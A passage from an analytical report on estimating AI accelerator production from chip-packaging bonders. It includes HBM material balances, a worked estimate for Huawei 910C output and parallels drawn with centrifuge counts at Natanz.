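Hybrid bonding will change both the rate and the yield. *Thermo-compression Bonding Assembly Technology* (2023), also from Kulicke & Soffa, reports 1,000 to 2,000 placements an hour for hybrid bonders and up to 1,200 for the company's own thermal compression process. The speeds overlap, but hybrid bonding is much more sensitive to dust. In the presentation's illustration, the same density of particles leaves 10 of 16 small dies good, 1 of 4 larger ones, and none if a single die covers the whole area.

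Thermal compression bonds typically succeed at least 99.8 percent of the time, according to the presentation. At that rate, about 98 percent of twelve-die stacks would have no failed bonds, compared with 89 percent if each bond succeeded 99 percent of the time. Kulicke & Soffa sells thermal compression machines and had a reason to stress the contrast, but an analyst who applied one process's yield to the other could still make a large error.

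A count limited to thermal compression bonders would also cover a shrinking share of the industry. TrendForce relays a scenario in which half of all HBM production uses hybrid bonding by 2028 and the market for hybrid bonders reaches 2.8 trillion won, or about 700 machines at the quoted price of 4 billion won each.

What counts as one machine may become less clear. Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes a product that combines a bonder with equipment for cleaning surfaces, treating them with plasma and measuring alignment. One plant might install a single Kinex where another has several separate tools.

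TSMC is preparing a process that replaces the round wafer with a square panel, and Hanwha Semitech expected to start booking revenue from panel-level equipment in the third quarter of 2026 (Fan 2026, *Hanwha Semitech expands packaging tools as TCB turns profitable*). A 300 mm wafer has room for 16 interposers the size of a B200's. A square panel 340 mm on a side, the largest that Besi's CHAMEO bonder accepts, would have room for 36, so an analyst who treated panels as wafers would underestimate capacity by more than half. An estimate based on placements would be more reliable, because each package still needs the same number of chips.

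Larger packages need different bonders as well. Chiang (2026) reports in *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch* that Hanmi now offers five systems for AI packages of increasing size. According to 이, customers' die and substrate sizes vary so much that one model can hardly serve them all. An analyst who knows which model a plant uses could therefore narrow down what the plant can make.

### Slow steps and shared machines

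Extra bonders, unlike extra centrifuges, add output only if the other steps in the line can keep up. Applied Materials notes that polishing takes longer in packaging than in ordinary chipmaking because the films are thicker. A plant whose polishers were already at full capacity could double its bonders without increasing its output. A sound estimate would calculate the capacity of every major step and take the lowest, but toolmakers and the trade press publish much less about polishers and moulding machines than about bonders.

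Chipmakers also use bonders on products other than accelerators. Intel owned nearly 300 thermal compression bonders in early 2022 and planned to double that number with a new plant in Malaysia. Patel says such machines make 500 to 1,000 placements an hour, so 300 of them could make 1.3 to 2.6 billion a year. At ten placements per accelerator, that is enough for 130 to 260 million accelerators, many times the number in the world. Patel explains that Intel had far more of these bonders than its advanced packaging required. It also used them on ordinary processors, because it cared more about yield and reliability than about the cost of the tools.

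Even a line built for advanced packaging may make more than one kind of chip. *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung is preparing a hybrid bonding line of about 50 machines for both memory and logic chips. We can't tell from the number of machines how Samsung will divide their time between the two.

Iran's centrifuges could also make two products, reactor fuel and bomb material, but analysts could measure both in separative work. For a packaging plant, analysts have to learn what share of time goes to accelerators from other sources, such as customers' orders or inspectors in the plant.

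### A material balance for packages

For a packaging plant, the nearest equivalent to the uranium balance at Natanz is a balance of chips. For a package with eight HBM stacks:

Stacks received = 8 × (working packages + failed packages) + stacks lost earlier + increase in stocks and unfinished packages

A failed package uses up memory too, because the plant has to throw away whatever is attached to it. Suppose each package holds eight memory stacks, and a plant receives 8,000 stacks, loses none before packaging and ends the period with the same stocks as it started. If it ships 800 accelerators and shows inspectors 200 failed ones, every stack is accounted for. If it can show only 150 failures, 400 stacks are missing, enough for 50 more packages. Inspectors can do the same calculation with logic dies as a second check.

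Chips are easier to count than gas, and manufacturers can mark each one. But a plant could hide good accelerators by recording them as scrap. If it started a million packages and declared a yield of 75 percent when the true yield was 80 percent, it would have 50,000 undeclared accelerators. Inspectors would need to test the scrap or watch the plant destroy it.

Unfinished packages correspond to the hold-up at Natanz, the uranium still inside the plant. If packaging and testing take eight weeks, which is Epoch AI's figure, a line running at a steady pace would always contain about 15 percent of a year's output, or more than 60 percent of a quarter's. A quarterly balance would therefore depend heavily on how well inspectors counted the unfinished packages.

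Epoch AI has already applied a rough version of this check to the world's HBM. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers it tracks did not account for about $2.65 billion of HBM, or 36 percent of supply. In the next quarter, the gap fell to about $940 million, or 15 percent. US controls on HBM took effect between the two quarters. The 7 million stacks that Samsung reportedly delivered to China just before the controls would have cost $1.3 to $1.7 billion, about half or more of the first gap.

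The match is encouraging, but Epoch AI already knew about the stockpiling when it interpreted the figures. The four designers had used 64 to 68 percent of supply throughout 2024, so the unexplained share was high all year. Only its dollar value and its later fall suggest a rush before the controls. Someone who hadn't seen the news reports might have attributed the gap to other customers or model errors.

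### A worked estimate for ten bonders

Suppose a plant uses ten of Besi's TC advanced bonders to make 910Cs. Each bonder can place up to 1,000 chips an hour with its two heads. It can handle HBM stacks, which measure about 11 by 11 mm, but not an accelerator's large logic dies. Another machine would have to place those, so each 910C needs eight placements from the ten bonders.

If the tools ran at top speed all year, they would make 87.6 million placements, enough for 10.95 million accelerators. That is more than half of the roughly 20 million leading AI chips in the world. Each column of the table starts from this nominal figure of 87.6 million placements and corrects it in steps.

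| Step | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placements per machine per hour | 500 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Share of the year running | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Placements a year | 21.9 million | 46.0 million | 83.2 million |
| Share of running time on accelerators | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Placements for accelerators | 5.5 million | 23.0 million | 83.2 million |
| Share of packages that work | 75% | 80% | 95% |
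| Placements in working packages | 4.1 million | 18.4 million | 79.1 million |
| Accelerators, at 8 placements each | 510,000 | 2.3 million | 9.9 million |
| Accelerators that 7 million HBM stacks allow | 660,000 | 700,000 | 830,000 |
| **Estimated output** | **510,000** | **700,000** | **830,000** |

The hourly speeds come from Patel's range for thermal compression bonders, whose upper end, 1,000 an hour, is also Besi's maximum. Dividing that maximum by three, as Kulicke & Soffa's figures might suggest, would probably count the time lost to heating and cooling twice, because the maximum matches the rate Kulicke & Soffa demonstrated, which already included both.

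The 95 percent running time is Besi's figure for uptime, the share of time a machine is ready to work, whether or not it has work to do. The lower running times and the shares of time spent on accelerators are guesses. The low yield figure is the 75 percent that CSIS used for the 910C, the central figure is the 80 percent that Epoch AI assumed, and the high figure is the bottom of Epoch AI's range for TSMC's most mature process.

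The last correction assumes that the plant has 7 million HBM stacks for the year, the size of Samsung's last-minute deliveries to China. This reduces the ratio of the high estimate to the low one from 19 to 1.6, and the bonders still limit output only in the low case. The central estimate therefore depends more on the memory stock than on anything known about the machines.

An error in the bonder count would matter little except to the low estimate. With five bonders, the low estimate would halve to about 260,000, but the central one would stay at 700,000. Four bonders would be enough for the central case and one for the high case. With 13 million stacks instead of 7 million, the central estimate would rise to 1.3 million and the low one would not change.

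A country that had to make its own HBM would need many more bonders. Building 7 million eight-die stacks takes 56 million placements, eight times as many as putting the finished stacks on interposers. At the central speed and running time, that would occupy about twelve bonders for a year, or 24 with sixteen dies per stack. A count of bonders in memory plants is therefore more likely to show a real limit on output, although etching or polishing could still set a lower one.

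### Checking the result backwards

Calculating how much of a second input the estimate requires can show whether it is possible. Using all 7 million stacks means starting 875,000 packages, which requires 1.75 million logic dies. Even CSIS's lower estimate of the dies Huawei got from TSMC, 2 million, is enough, so the central estimate passes this check. Because the check gives only an upper limit, the estimate would also have passed if the true output were much lower.

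The central figure before the memory correction, 2.3 million accelerators, was too high. At a yield of 80 percent, it would have required 5.75 million logic dies and 23 million HBM stacks. That is 10 million more stacks than SemiAnalysis estimates China obtained from all foreign sources. An analyst who had started from the inputs would have seen that the bonders could not have been used at full capacity to make 910Cs.

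Huawei's shipments of about 812,000 Ascend chips in 2025 look close to the central estimate but don't confirm it. The ten bonders are hypothetical, and many of the chips were 910Bs, which need half as much memory.

Working backwards also shows how misleading an observed rate can be. In the central case, the ten bonders would place 7 million stacks a year, or 80 an hour for each installed machine, which is 8 percent of their maximum speed. The supply of memory and logic dies limits this rate, and with more dies the plant could raise its output from 700,000 to 2.3 million without buying a bonder or improving its process. Someone who saw only the output might instead blame poor machines or inexperienced operators. The FAS analysts faced a milder version of this problem in 2009, when a shortage of gas may have held down the rate at Natanz.

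For the same reason, the IR-1's ratio of observed to nominal output shows that nominal output can be far too high, but the ratio itself should not be used for bonders. Applying its 22 to 43 percent to the ten bonders would give 2.4 to 4.7 million accelerators, still at least three times the central estimate. The IR-1's shortfall came from an old design, breakage and the way Iran ran its cascades. A commercial bonder might run close to its maximum speed in an experienced plant with plenty of orders, or stand idle for most of the year in a plant short of memory.

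### What an estimate should publish

Many of the disputes over Iran lasted longer than they needed to because readers could not tell what an estimate contained. Someone who publishes an estimate based on packaging tools could avoid this by giving five things:

1. **The data.** The estimate should give the model and number of machines, the date of the count, and whether the machines were on order, delivered or running. It should also give the source of each figure, since several reports may repeat the same one.
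2. **The units.** A rate can refer to a machine or a head, and "HBM chips" can mean dies or stacks. Confusing uranium with uranium hexafluoride caused errors of almost 50 percent, while confusing a die with an eight-die stack causes an eightfold one.
3. **The assumptions.** Each should be labelled as measured, taken from a manufacturer or guessed. In the example, this would show that nobody has measured the running time or the share of time spent on accelerators.
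4. **The arithmetic.** Readers should be able to change an assumption and see the result, which they could not do with the Institute's 2011 breakout estimate.
5. **The limiting step.** The estimate should state which input or machine sets the result, and how much the plant could make if that limit disappeared.

It should also state whether the main figure is a best guess or a worst case. Someone forecasting next year's supply of 910Cs from the imaginary plant would use 700,000. Inspectors worried about a secret stock of memory might prefer 9.9 million, the most the bonders could handle under the favourable assumptions. Both figures are for the same ten machines, so a reader who sees only one needs to know its purpose.
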